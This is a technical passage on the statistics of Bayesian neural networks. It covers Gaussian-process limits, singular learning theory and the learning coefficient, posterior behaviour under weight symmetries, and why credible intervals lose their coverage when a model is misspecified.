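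Trained networks show a similar split between directions. Maddox and colleagues trained a classifier with 2,181 weights on 1,000 points in the plane. They moved the weight vector by half its length within the 500 directions where the loss curved least, and none of the points changed label. A step one hundredth as long in the three directions of greatest curvature changed the decision boundary substantially.

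### Inputs outside the learned directions

If a new input moves a distance $c$ along an unseen direction $v_j$, the predicted mean in linear regression stays the same and the posterior variance rises by $c^2\tau^2$. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) derive this for any normal prior with mean zero in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. The wider interval is a sensible warning, but the added width comes entirely from the prior. If the input lies wholly in the unseen direction, the interval for $x^T\theta$ is $\pm1.96c\tau$, and its coverage is again either 100% or 0%.

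In a network with nonlinear units, the mean prediction changes too. Izmailov and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which the corner pixels are always black. Black pixels have the value zero, so the first-layer weights attached to the corner pixels never affect the output, and their posterior equals their prior. If noise brightens the corner pixels in a test image, each posterior draw multiplies them by random weights. Because the units are nonlinear, these random effects don't average to zero. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes these weights towards zero, so the corner pixels don't affect the trained network's output.

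The loss of accuracy can be large. On ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a Bayesian network outperformed a network with the same architecture and a single set of trained weights by more than five percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for the single network. Izmailov and colleagues then reduced the prior variance of the first-layer weights in directions where the training inputs hardly varied, which raised one network's accuracy on noisy MNIST images from 33% to 58%. Like Wakayama and Imaizumi, they had to change the prior because the training data contain no information about these weights.

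### Infinitely many features

The inputs in linear regression, called *features*, can be any fixed functions of the original variables. In one of MacKay's examples, a curve through 37 data points is a weighted sum of 60 bell-shaped functions, and its error bars widen where the data are sparse. Adding more functions of the same width did not significantly change the model's predictions. This suggests that the number of features could grow to infinity without causing problems, which can be shown algebraically.

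Let $f(x)=\phi(x)^T\theta$, where $\phi(x)$ is the vector of $d$ features. Under the prior, the values of $f$ at any set of inputs are jointly normal, with covariance

$$k(x,x')=\tau^2\,\phi(x)^T\phi(x').$$

A random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal is a *Gaussian process*, and $k$ is its *kernel*. Let $K$ be the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs and $k_x$ the vector of kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs. Conditioning on the data gives

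$$E[f(x)\mid y]=k_x^T(K+\sigma^2I_n)^{-1}y,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(f(x)\mid y)=k(x,x)-k_x^T(K+\sigma^2I_n)^{-1}k_x .$$

The features appear only through the kernel, so $d$ can be infinite as long as the kernel is finite. The effective number of parameters is the sum of $\kappa_i/(\kappa_i+\sigma^2)$ over the $n$ eigenvalues $\kappa_i$ of $K$, which is still at most $n$.

Wide neural networks lead to the same model. A *Bayesian neural network* has a prior on its weights and averages its predictions over their posterior. Consider a network with $m$ hidden units,

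$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\psi(u_j^Tx),$$

where $\psi$ is the nonlinear *activation function* and all the weights have independent $N(0,1)$ priors. The output is a sum of $m$ independent terms with the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, its values at any fixed set of inputs become jointly normal as $m$ grows, with kernel $E[\psi(u^Tx)\psi(u^Tx')]$. Radford Neal showed this in the 1990s, and later researchers extended it to networks with many layers.

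Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) prove in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* that the posterior over functions has the corresponding limit. The posterior is the prior over functions multiplied by the likelihood and divided by a constant. The likelihood is continuous and bounded, and it depends on the weights only through the outputs at the training inputs, so when the prior converges, the integrals that define the posterior also converge. With Gaussian noise, the limit is the Gaussian process posterior above. In classification, the limiting posterior also exists but isn't Gaussian.

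To check the result, Hron and colleagues drew two million weight vectors from the prior for networks with three hidden layers and accepted each with a probability proportional to its likelihood. The accepted draws are exact samples from the posterior. As the width increased from 1 to 1,000, the posterior mean and covariance approached those of the Gaussian process. The method is practical only for very small data sets, since fewer than 9,000 of the two million draws were accepted at any width.

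The data barely change the distribution of any single weight in a wide network. If we rescale the weights so that their prior variance stays at 1, the posterior of any fixed group of them converges to the prior as width grows, except for the bias added to the final output. The reason is easiest to see in linear regression, where the data remove at most $n\tau^2$ of the total prior variance $d\tau^2$. The average share removed per coefficient is therefore at most $n/d$, which goes to zero as $d$ grows with $n$ fixed. Many tiny changes in the weights can still add up to a large change in the function. This limit concerns the exact posterior; a common approximation that treats the weights as independent can lose the information about the function as well.

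### What the kernel decides

The activation function, the network's depth and the prior variances of the weights determine the kernel. Because $n$ is fixed while the width grows, the kernel still influences every prediction in the limit.

A single observation is enough to show this. The table compares two infinitely wide networks, one with the identity activation $\psi(z)=z$ and one with the *ReLU*, $\psi(z)=\max(0,z)$. Both have one hidden layer, no biases and prior variance 1 for the output at any input of length 1. The observation is $y=1$ with noise variance 0.01. Each entry is a posterior mean and standard deviation.

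| New input, relative to the observed one | Identity | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| The same | $0.99\pm0.10$ | $0.99\pm0.10$ |
| At a right angle | $0.00\pm1.00$ | $0.32\pm0.95$ |
| Opposite | $-0.99\pm0.10$ | $0.00\pm1.00$ |

The two networks make the same prediction at the observed input. At the opposite input, the identity network's posterior is tightly concentrated near $-1$, while the ReLU network's posterior is still its prior. Observations at the opposite input would bring the two into agreement there, but more hidden units would not, since both networks already have infinitely many.

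The Gaussian process result therefore involves a different limit from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. It holds the data fixed and lets the number of weights go to infinity, whereas Bernstein–von Mises holds the number of weights fixed and lets the number of observations go to infinity. The normal posterior of a wide regression network is not evidence for Bernstein–von Mises, because its normality comes from applying the central limit theorem to hidden units rather than observations, and the prior already has it.

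Taking the limits one after the other also fails to recover the theorem's guarantees. If the width goes to infinity first, the unknown is a whole function, and Cox and Freedman found that credible balls can lose their coverage in that case. If the sample size goes to infinity at a fixed width, some weights remain undetermined because different settings give the same function, much like the two coefficients with equal inputs.

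### Whether finite networks become confident

A third possibility is to let the network and the data set grow together. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, ask whether the predictive distribution at a new input then becomes narrow. To simplify the problem, they restrict the inner weights to a finite list of candidate values and keep a normal prior on the final-layer weights. For each candidate, the final layer is a Bayesian linear regression whose predictive distribution is exactly normal. The full predictive distribution is a mixture of these normal distributions, with more weight on candidates that explain the training data better.

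In one set of experiments, Fisher and Marzouk drew 200,000 candidates from a normal distribution for networks with one hidden layer and 10, 100 or 1,000 inputs. The predictive distribution often had several separate peaks, so an approximation built around one good candidate would have understated the uncertainty. The variance tended to fall as the training set grew, even when the network grew in proportion. Fisher and Marzouk warn that this decline may be an artifact of the finite list, because with more data the candidates differ more in how well they fit, and one can dominate merely because no other candidate on the list fits nearly as well.

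They therefore constructed 1,000 candidates that explain the training data equally well, and put all the prior probability on them. Many of these candidates make different predictions at new inputs, and none is just a relabelled or rescaled copy of another. With this prior, the predictive distribution did not narrow as the numbers of observations, inputs and hidden units grew in proportion. Its variance increased in the cases they plot, which have 0.7 observations per input.

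These results come from simulations, and no theorem supports them. The prior in the second set is also unusual. Fisher and Marzouk use the training targets to construct the candidates, so an analyst could not have chosen this prior before seeing the data. The experiment shows that a growing network can have many functions that fit the training data well but disagree elsewhere. It is still unknown whether an ordinary normal prior gives those functions enough weight to keep predictions uncertain. The distribution of the constructed weights is close to the normal prior and only slightly wider, but this comparison is made one weight at a time and does not account for correlations between weights.

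The way the network grows also helps keep its predictions uncertain. With 100 inputs and 170 hidden units, it has 17,170 weights, or about 245 for each of 70 observations. Doubling the inputs, hidden units and observations gives about 488 weights per observation. The number of weights grows like $n^2$, so this regime is more extreme than the one in logistic regression, where $d/n$ is fixed. Fisher and Marzouk leave for future work how fast a network must grow, relative to its training set, to keep its predictions from narrowing.

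## Neural networks in which different weights give the same function

In linear regression with more coefficients than observations, part of the posterior stays equal to the prior because there is too little data. In a neural network this can happen even with unlimited data, because many settings of the weights give exactly the same function. Write $w$ for the weights and $f_w$ for the function they give. If the likelihood depends on $w$ only through $f_w$, Bayes' rule splits the posterior into two factors:

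$$\pi(w\mid\text{data})=\pi(f_w\mid\text{data})\;\pi(w\mid f_w).$$

The factor $\pi(w\mid f_w)$ is the prior distribution over the weights that give the function $f_w$. It does not depend on the data, so it stays the same however many observations there are. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem may still hold for the function, but it cannot hold for the weights unless this factor is trivial.

### Two weights and one slope

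The smallest example is a network with one input, one hidden unit and no nonlinearity:

$$f(x)=a\,b\,x .$$

Suppose the noise variance is 1, the inputs have mean square 1, and the weights $a$ and $b$ both have $N(0,\tau^2)$ priors. The data can determine only the slope $\beta=ab$. If the true slope is 1, the weights could be 1 and 1, 5 and 0.2, or $-2$ and $-0.5$. The solutions form the hyperbola $ab=1$, which has one branch for positive weights and one for negative weights.

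The gradient of $abx$ with respect to $(a,b)$ is $(bx,ax)$, so the Fisher information is

$$I(a,b)=\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab\\ ab & a^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \det I(a,b)=a^2b^2-(ab)^2=0 .$$

This matrix has no inverse at any value of the weights, so the theorem's normal distribution does not exist. The information is zero in the direction $(a,-b)$, which is tangent to the curve.

A change of coordinates shows where the posterior goes instead. For a positive slope, write $a=\pm\sqrt\beta\,e^{t}$ and $b=\pm\sqrt\beta\,e^{-t}$, with the same sign for both, so that $t$ gives the position along the curve. This change preserves area, $da\,db=d\beta\,dt$. The posterior density of $(\beta,t)$ is therefore proportional to the likelihood of $\beta$ times the prior density at the corresponding weights. As the data accumulate, $\beta$ converges to 1 and the density of $t$ converges to

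$$\text{constant}\times\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\cosh 2t}{\tau^2}\Big),$$

with half the probability on each branch. The prior variance appears in this limit and $n$ does not. The table gives the central 95% range for the size of $a$, ignoring its sign, after infinitely many observations.

| Prior standard deviation $\tau$ | 95% range for the size of $a$ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 to 1.59 |
| 1 | 0.44 to 2.27 |
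| 3 | 0.20 to 5.0 |

Two analysts with different priors can disagree almost completely about the weights even when they agree about the slope $ab$. Suppose the first uses prior standard deviations of 3 for $a$ and $1/3$ for $b$, and the second uses the reverse. The prior distribution of $ab$ depends only on the product of the two standard deviations, so both analysts have the same prior for the slope. After any data set, they also have the same posterior for the slope and make the same predictions. But in the limit, the first analyst's 95% interval for the size of $a$ runs from 1.3 to 6.8, and the second's runs from 0.15 to 0.76. The total variation distance between their posteriors for the weights tends to about 0.995, so the effect of the prior does not disappear with more data. If the true weights are both 1, both analysts' intervals miss the true value in almost every large data set.

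The prior density of the slope $\beta$ is continuous and positive at 1, so the Bernstein–von Mises theorem still applies to $\beta$ in the usual way. Credible intervals for $\beta$ therefore have the right coverage.

### A true slope of zero

If the true slope is zero, the solutions are $a=0$ with any $b$, and $b=0$ with any $a$. They form two lines that cross at the origin. The expected excess loss, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, is

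$$K(a,b)=\tfrac12a^2b^2 .$$

At a point $(a,0)$ with $a\neq0$, the Fisher information about $b$ is $a^2$ and the information about $a$ is zero. At the origin the whole matrix is zero. The posterior around the line $b=0$ is therefore about $1/(|a|\sqrt n)$ wide, and it widens towards the origin. The posterior has a matching strip around the line $a=0$, so it is shaped like a cross, which no single normal distribution resembles.

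We can integrate out $b$ exactly. If the least-squares estimate of the slope happens to be zero, the posterior density of $a$ is proportional to

$$\frac{e^{-a^2/(2\tau^2)}}{\sqrt{na^2+1/\tau^2}} .$$

For moderate values of $a$, this density falls like $1/|a|$, far more slowly than a normal density. The area under $1/|a|$ is infinite near zero, so as $n$ grows, more of the probability moves towards the crossing point, but very slowly. With $\tau=1$, the probability that at least one of the two weights exceeds 0.5 in absolute value is 85% under the prior, about 52% after 100 observations, 30% after ten thousand and 21% after a million.

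Because the posterior concentrates at one point, two priors that are continuous and positive there give posteriors that converge to each other, although neither posterior becomes normal. For the two analysts above, the total variation distance between the posteriors is still about 0.29 after a million observations, and it shrinks only like $1/\log n$. The posterior may also concentrate at weights other than those that generated the data. If the data came from $a=1$ and $b=0$, the central 95% interval for $a$ excludes 1 once $n$ is large enough.

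### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* describes what replaces the classical limit in a *singular model*, one whose Fisher information matrix has no inverse at some parameter values. It starts from the *evidence*, the probability that a model assigns to the whole data set before anyone has fitted it:

$$Z_n=\int\prod_{i=1}^n p(X_i\mid w)\,\pi(w)\,dw .$$

In a model that meets the Bernstein–von Mises conditions, the posterior occupies a region about $1/\sqrt n$ wide in each of $d$ directions. The prior probability of such a region is of order $n^{-d/2}$, which gives

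$$-\log Z_n=nS_n+\frac d2\log n+O_p(1),$$

where $nS_n$ is the negative log-likelihood of the true distribution and $O_p(1)$ is a remainder that stays bounded in probability. Each parameter costs $\tfrac12\log n$. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives Watanabe's general version:

$$-\log Z_n=nS_n+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1).$$

The number $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient* and the whole number $m$ is its *multiplicity*. Both describe how much prior probability lies near the solutions. If $v(\varepsilon)$ is the prior probability of weights with excess loss at most $\varepsilon$, then for small $\varepsilon$

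$$v(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\big(\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)^{m-1}.$$

Weights with an excess loss much above $1/n$ contribute little to the evidence, so the evidence is of the same order as $e^{-nS_n}v(1/n)$.

For the product model with a true slope of zero, take a uniform prior on the square where both weights lie between $-1$ and 1, and drop the factor $\tfrac12$ from the loss. The condition $a^2b^2\le\varepsilon$ means $|ab|\le\delta$ with $\delta=\sqrt\varepsilon$. In the quarter of the square where both weights are positive, every $b$ is allowed if $a\le\delta$, and otherwise $b$ can be at most $\delta/a$. The total area is

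$$4\Big(\delta+\int_\delta^1\frac{\delta}{a}\,da\Big)=4\sqrt\varepsilon\,\Big(1+\tfrac12\log\frac1\varepsilon\Big).$$

So the product model has $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$. For a regular model with two parameters and loss $a^2+b^2$, the area is $\pi\varepsilon$, which gives $\lambda=d/2=1$ and $m=1$. At $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, the area of near-solutions is about 0.032 for the product model and 0.000003 for the regular one, which is about ten thousand times smaller.

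Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, use an equivalent definition that makes the calculation even shorter. They integrate a power of the loss, here

$$\int_{-1}^1\!\int_{-1}^1(a^2b^2)^z\,da\,db=\Big(\frac{2}{2z+1}\Big)^2 ,$$

and look for the largest value of $z$ at which the result becomes infinite. That value is $-\lambda$, and the order of the divergence is $m$. Here it is a double pole at $z=-1/2$.

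With ten thousand observations, the classical penalty $\tfrac d2\log n$ is 9.2, while $\tfrac12\log n-\log\log n$ is 2.4. The usual *Bayesian information criterion*, a score for comparing models, uses the classical penalty and would therefore penalize the product model considerably too much. When the slope is nonzero, the near-solutions form a strip of width about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ around a smooth curve, so $\lambda$ is still $1/2$ but $m=1$.

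The learning coefficient also determines predictive accuracy. The expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the Bayesian predictive distribution is $\lambda/n$ to leading order. The product model therefore predicts as well as a regular model with one parameter, even though the posterior for its two weights may stay wide.

### When the prior changes $\lambda$

A smooth prior that is positive at all the solutions does not affect $\lambda$ or $m$. Changing the width of a normal prior alters only the bounded remainder in the expansion. The posterior for the weights can still depend heavily on the prior. With a true slope of 1, both analysts in the earlier example have $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=1$, but their posteriors for the weights hardly overlap.

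A prior that vanishes or becomes infinite at the solutions can change $\lambda$. If its density is proportional to $|ab|^s$ near the two lines, the same integral gives $\lambda=(s+1)/2$. A density proportional to $|ab|$ raises $\lambda$ from $1/2$ to 1 because it puts less probability near the solutions. A density proportional to $|ab|^{-1/2}$, which is infinite on both lines, lowers $\lambda$ to $1/4$. A prior that is zero in a small square around the origin and positive elsewhere leaves $\lambda$ at $1/2$ but reduces the multiplicity to 1, because the extra logarithm came from the point where the lines cross.

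### Larger networks and gradient descent

For most networks nobody has calculated $\lambda$ exactly. Aoyagi, partly with Watanabe, found it for linear networks and for some networks with one hidden layer, including ReLU networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives an upper bound for smooth activation functions.

Take a network with one input, one output, $H$ hidden units and no biases, and suppose the true function is zero. The bound on $\lambda$ depends on $H$ and the powers that appear in the activation function's Taylor series. For the *swish* function, a smooth relative of the ReLU, these powers are 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Starting with the smallest, we subtract the powers from $H$ one at a time until the remainder is smaller than the next power, then divide the remainder by that power. The bound is half the sum of this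 fraction and the number of powers subtracted. With ten hidden units, subtracting 1, 2 and 4 leaves 3, which is half of the next power, 6. So $\lambda$ is at most $3.5/2=1.75$, compared with $d/2=10$ for the network's 20 weights. Kurumadani shows that with a single input the bound agrees with the values already known. If the true function needs some hidden units, each of their weights adds the usual $1/2$ to the bound, and only the weights of the spare units add less.

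The theory describes Bayesian posteriors, but practitioners usually train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss. In the product model, gradient descent with very small steps and no penalty on the weights keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant, so the starting point, rather than the posterior, determines the final weights. If the true slope is 1, a network that starts at $(0.1,0.1)$ ends at $(1,1)$, and one that starts at $(2,0.1)$ ends near $(2.06,0.49)$.

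Levine calls it a central open question whether the geometry that governs Bayesian learning also predicts the solutions that gradient descent finds. Lau and colleagues found some suggestive evidence. When they trained an image classifier with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, the estimated local learning coefficient fell and test accuracy rose. They still regard the coefficient's link with generalization outside the Bayesian setting as unknown. One difficulty is that the coefficient is defined at local minima of the loss, while gradient descent can spend long periods near saddle points.

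### Permutation, rescaling and splitting

Real networks have nonlinear units. Consider a network with $p$ inputs, one hidden layer of $M$ ReLU neurons and no biases:

$$f_w(x)=\sum_{m=1}^M v_m\,\max(0,u_m^Tx),$$

where $u_m$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $m$ and $v_m$ is its outgoing weight. Three kinds of change leave this function as it was.

*Permutation* swaps two neurons together with their weights. Ten different neurons can appear in $10!$ orders, or about 3.6 million. Each order is a separate point in weight space, so permutation alone would allow the posterior to have a normal peak around each one.

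*Rescaling* multiplies a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divides its outgoing weight by the same number. Varying this number traces out a curve like one branch of $ab=1$, and a normal prior again gives balanced weights higher density than very unequal ones.

*Splitting* replaces one neuron with $k$ scaled copies, so it requires spare neurons. An *overparametrized* network, which in this section means one with more hidden neurons than the true function requires, has them. Copy $m$ gets a share $c_m$, where the shares are non-negative and add up to 1, and we multiply all the original neuron's weights by $\sqrt{c_m}$. For instance, shares of 0.64 and 0.36 multiply the original weights by 0.8 and 0.6. The incoming and outgoing factors combine to give $c_m$, so the copies together contribute exactly what the original did. The sum of squared weights also stays the same, so splitting,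 unlike rescaling, leaves both the likelihood and the normal prior density unchanged.

### How the copies divide a neuron

Shares may not be equally likely even if the likelihood and the prior density are the same for all of them. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, derive this from the volume around each solution. They consider the posterior within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the *minimum-norm set*, the solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights, and let $\varepsilon$ go to zero.

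Each copy is a vector of $p+1$ weights with length proportional to $r=\sqrt{c_m}$. In $p+1$ dimensions, the surface of a sphere of radius $r$ is proportional to $r^p$, so there is more room around a longer vector. This contributes a factor $c_m^{p/2}$, and converting from lengths to shares contributes $c_m^{-1/2}$. The density of the shares is therefore proportional to

$$\prod_{m=1}^k c_m^{\frac{p+1}{2}-1},$$

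which is the symmetric Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to $(p+1)/2$. It contains neither $n$ nor the prior variance. With two copies and one input, the share of either copy is uniform between 0 and 1. With five inputs, 95% of the probability lies between 0.15 and 0.85, and with a hundred inputs it lies between 0.40 and 0.60. If we stay on the set itself and ignore the surrounding volume, all the parameters are $1/2$ and very uneven splits become the most likely.

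The result holds for a fixed assignment of copies to original neurons and assumes that the volume in the remaining directions does not depend on the shares. It also assumes that the neighbourhood has the same width everywhere, whereas the width of an actual posterior varies. In the product model, for example, the strip around $ab=1$ is about half as wide at $(3,1/3)$ as at $(1,1)$. The minimum-norm set is also only a small part of the solutions, since it excludes unbalanced rescalings. The Dirichlet law is therefore best regarded as describing one part of the posterior.

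### Weights that resemble their prior

Spare neurons also keep the posterior distribution of each weight close to its prior. Kobialka and colleagues call this *prior conformity* and show it by extending the product model to $M$ hidden units, so that the slope is $\sum_m a_mb_m$. Given the slope $\beta$, each weight has mean zero and its variance differs from the prior variance $\tau^2$ by order $1/M^2$. The covariance between $a_m$ and $b_m$ is $\beta/M$. With a hundred units, each weight has nearly its prior distribution, even if the data have determined the slope very precisely. Hron and colleagues found a similar return to the prior in very wide networks with a fixed data set, but here it persists when the data determine the function completely.

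A further result applies to ReLU networks of any depth without biases. Suppose every weight has prior variance $\tau^2$, and layer $l$ has $d_l$ weights $W_l$. Under the posterior, the quantity

$$\frac{E\|W_l\|^2}{\tau^2}-d_l$$

is the same for every layer. It is zero before any data arrive, and its value afterwards depends on the data. The data therefore change the expected squared length of each layer by the same amount, regardless of how many weights share the change. Take a network with five inputs, four hidden layers of 16 neurons and one output, and let $\tau=1$. If the data add 16 to each layer's expected squared length, that is 1 per weight in the output layer and 0.2 in the first layer, but only 0.06 between hidden layers. The weights in the middle have the least reason to depart from their prior.

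Kobialka and colleagues tested these ideas with unusually large samples. For a network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons, they drew 10 million posterior samples from 10,000 Markov chains on a set of 1,503 aerofoil noise measurements. On 351 radar observations of the ionosphere, they drew 8 million samples from 8,000 chains. The distributions of the middle layers' weights closely matched their normal priors, while those in the first and last layers had several peaks or were tightly concentrated. The posterior of a small network with one hidden layer, sampled 8 million times on the aerofoil data, instead had clearly separated peaks and symmetric patterns. A small image classifier showed the same pattern as the large networks.

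The weights in the larger networks were still strongly related to one another, so the joint posterior differed from the prior. Prediction quality levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains, which suggests that chains in different regions of weight space had found similar functions. Each chain began from a separately trained network and all chains counted equally, so if the chains rarely move between regions, the smooth histograms partly reflect the trained weights where they started.

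### The function narrows while the weights stay spread out

Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, compares uncertainty about the function with uncertainty about the weights. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from limited knowledge, not from noise in the observations, and researchers often describe it as the kind that more data will remove. Rügamer shows that if the posterior concentrates on the weights that give one function, the variance of every prediction goes to zero, although the covariance matrix of the weights need not.

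The analysis covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, no biases and a normal prior. It assumes that the network can represent the true function exactly, that the true function has no redundant neurons, and that no two of its neurons have parallel incoming weights. Under these assumptions, a larger network can reproduce the function only by splitting the true neurons and adding neurons that contribute nothing.

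In the experiments, the true function had five inputs and five hidden neurons. Rügamer fitted networks with 5, 10, 20 and 40 neurons to between 64 and 16,384 noisy observations. The largest network had 240 weights, so it had 68 observations per weight in the largest data set. As $n$ grew, the predictions of the five-neuron network converged to the true function, while the total posterior variance of its weights stayed roughly constant. In the wider networks, the shares of the copies closely followed the Dirichlet law for groups of 2 to 14 copies. Individual chains moved freely between different shares, but the expected number of changes in the order of the neurons was below one per chain.

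With a fixed prior, the posterior for a network with no spare neurons stays spread along the rescaling curves, just as it does along $ab=1$. Rügamer argues that it converges to equal point masses at the different orderings of the weight vector with the smallest sum of squares. This claim is too strong, because that vector is the limit of the posterior's peak, not of the whole posterior.

The balance result of Kobialka and colleagues confirms this. It implies that, for a single neuron with five inputs and one output, the expected squared length of the incoming weights exceeds that of the outgoing weight by exactly $4\tau^2$ at every sample size. In the proposed limit the two are equal. In Rügamer's simulations the variance within one ordering did fall to nearly zero, possibly because the prior was narrow compared with the true weights, which would keep the spread along the curves small.

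### If only the function matters

One might reply that nobody needs to know the weights, because a network is a tool for computing a function, and two weight vectors that give the same function are equivalent for that purpose.

This reply is right about prediction. Predictions from the exact posterior depend only on $\pi(f_w\mid\text{data})$, because the other factor cancels. In the product model, the slope has a normal limit and correct coverage, the expected predictive error is that of a one-parameter model, and the two analysts make the same forecasts even though they disagree about $a$. The prior can still affect predictions where there are no data, as the choice of kernel did for wide networks, but this would happen even if every function had only one set of weights.

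The reply does not help someone who wants an interval for a particular weight, for example to decide whether a connection matters or can be removed. In large samples, the 95% interval for $a$ covers the true value nearly always or almost never, depending on where the true weights lie on the curve. A convention can give the question a definite answer, such as requiring $a=b$ in the product model when the slope is positive, or listing the neurons in order of size. Ordering the neurons rules out permutations but still allows rescaling and splitting.

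Some measures of uncertainty also depend on the weights. Rügamer simulated *active learning*, in which an analyst keeps collecting labelled data until the model is certain enough. In a network with 40 neurons, a measure based on the variance of the weights stayed almost constant as the data set grew from 64 to 16,384 observations. A measure based on the function passed the stopping threshold at the fifth round, so an analyst who relied on the weights would have kept paying for labels they didn't need.

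A similar problem affects *elastic weight consolidation*, a method for learning a new task without forgetting an old one. It penalises changes to weights that seem important for the old task. In Rügamer's test, the network had 20 neurons but needed only five, and the usual importance scores for groups of equivalent neurons were about seven times too large. The network therefore adapted too little to the new task, and correcting the scores reduced its error. Convergence checks for Markov chains can also mislead, by indicating a discrepancy between chains that have reached the same function with different weights.

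Even prediction is at risk if an analyst replaces the exact posterior with a normal distribution around one peak. In the product model with a true slope of 1 and $\tau=1$, the posterior has peaks near $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. At $(1,1)$, the Laplace approximation becomes infinitely narrow in the direction that changes the slope, but along the flat direction it has the form

$$a=1+s,\qquad b=1-s,\qquad s\sim N(0,\tfrac14).$$

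The solutions lie on a curve, but the flat direction is a straight line, so a draw from the approximation has slope $1-s^2$. This slope has mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.35 even after infinitely many observations. With $\tau=3$, the mean slope is $-1.25$, which has the wrong sign. The exact posterior for the slope has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$ around the correct value.

This error disappears if the analyst also replaces the network with its linear approximation at the peak, because moving along the flat direction does not change the slope to first order. This does not work at a crossing point, such as the origin when the true slope is zero, because the linear approximation there is zero in every direction and so predicts a slope of exactly zero with no uncertainty.

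## A model that is wrong: the prior washes out but the interval misleads

Nearly every example so far has assumed a well-specified model, and most of the failures came from the prior's lasting influence. When the model is misspecified, the posterior can become normal and stop depending on the prior, but its intervals still have the wrong coverage however large the sample is.

### The wrong noise variance

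Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with a normal mean. Suppose an analyst assumes that measurements follow $N(\theta,1)$, but their true variance is 4 because the instrument is twice as noisy as its maker claims. As in the radon survey, the prior for a single mean washes out, because the posterior approaches $N(\bar x,1/n)$ as $n$ grows under any $N(0,\tau^2)$ prior.

Over repeated data sets, however, $\bar x$ has variance $4/n$. Writing $\bar x=\theta_0+2Z/\sqrt n$ with $Z$ standard normal, the coverage of the 95% interval is

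$$P\Big(|\bar x-\theta_0|\le\frac{1.96}{\sqrt n}\Big)=P\Big(\frac{2|Z|}{\sqrt n}\le\frac{1.96}{\sqrt n}\Big)=P(|Z|\le0.98)\approx0.67 .$$

The sample size cancels, so more data do not help. The table shows the coverage for other true variances.

| True variance | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 25 | 30% |
| 100 | 16% |

The problem in this example is easy to fix by treating the variance as a second unknown parameter. The interval for the mean then has the right coverage in large samples, even if the measurements aren't normal. But the same wrong model can still give an unreliable interval for the variance. If the measurements follow a double-exponential distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, a 95% interval for the variance covers the true value only about 78% of the time.

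### What the posterior converges to

Let the observations be independent draws from a distribution $P_0$ with density $p_0$, which need not belong to the model. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from $P_0$ to the model's distribution at $\theta$ is

$$K(\theta)=E_{P_0}\Big[\log\frac{p_0(X)}{p_\theta(X)}\Big].$$

It measures how much worse $p_\theta$ predicts new observations than the true density does, when we score predictions by the logarithm of the density. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameter that minimises $K$. Two matrices describe the model there:

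$$V=-E_{P_0}\big[\nabla^2\log p_{\theta^*}(X)\big],\qquad J=E_{P_0}\big[\dot\ell_{\theta^*}(X)\,\dot\ell_{\theta^*}(X)^T\big].$$

$V$ is the expected curvature of the negative log-likelihood, and $J$ is the covariance of the score, the gradient of the log-likelihood. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that

$$d_{TV}\Big(\Pi(\cdot\mid X_1,\dots,X_n),\;N\big(\hat\theta_n,\,V^{-1}/n\big)\Big)\longrightarrow0\quad\text{in probability}.$$

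The conditions are close to the classical ones, with $\theta^*$ in place of $\theta_0$ and $V$ in place of the Fisher information.

The MLE is also centred on $\theta^*$, but its variance over repeated data sets is approximately

$$\frac{V^{-1}JV^{-1}}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the *sandwich* variance, because $J$ lies between two copies of $V^{-1}$. In the example with the noisy instrument, $V=1$ and $J=4$, so the posterior variance is $1/n$ and the sandwich variance is $4/n$. For a linear combination $a^T\theta$ of the parameters, the 95% interval covers $a^T\theta^*$ with limiting probability

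$$P\Bigg(|Z|\le1.96\sqrt{\frac{a^TV^{-1}a}{a^TV^{-1}JV^{-1}a}}\Bigg).$$

In a well-specified model, $V=J$ because a density always integrates to one. Differentiating $\int p_\theta(x)\,dx=1$ once gives $\int p_\theta\dot\ell_\theta\,dx=0$. Differentiating again gives

$$\int p_\theta\big(\nabla^2\log p_\theta+\dot\ell_\theta\dot\ell_\theta^T\big)\,dx=0 .$$

The two terms cancel when we average over $p_\theta$. If the data come from $p_0$ instead, the averages in $V$ and $J$ are over $p_0$, so $V$ and $J$ need not be equal.

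Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, adds that the sandwich variance is a lower bound on the variance of unbiased estimators of $\theta^*$ when the true distribution is unknown. A posterior with a smaller variance therefore implies a precision that no such estimator can reach.

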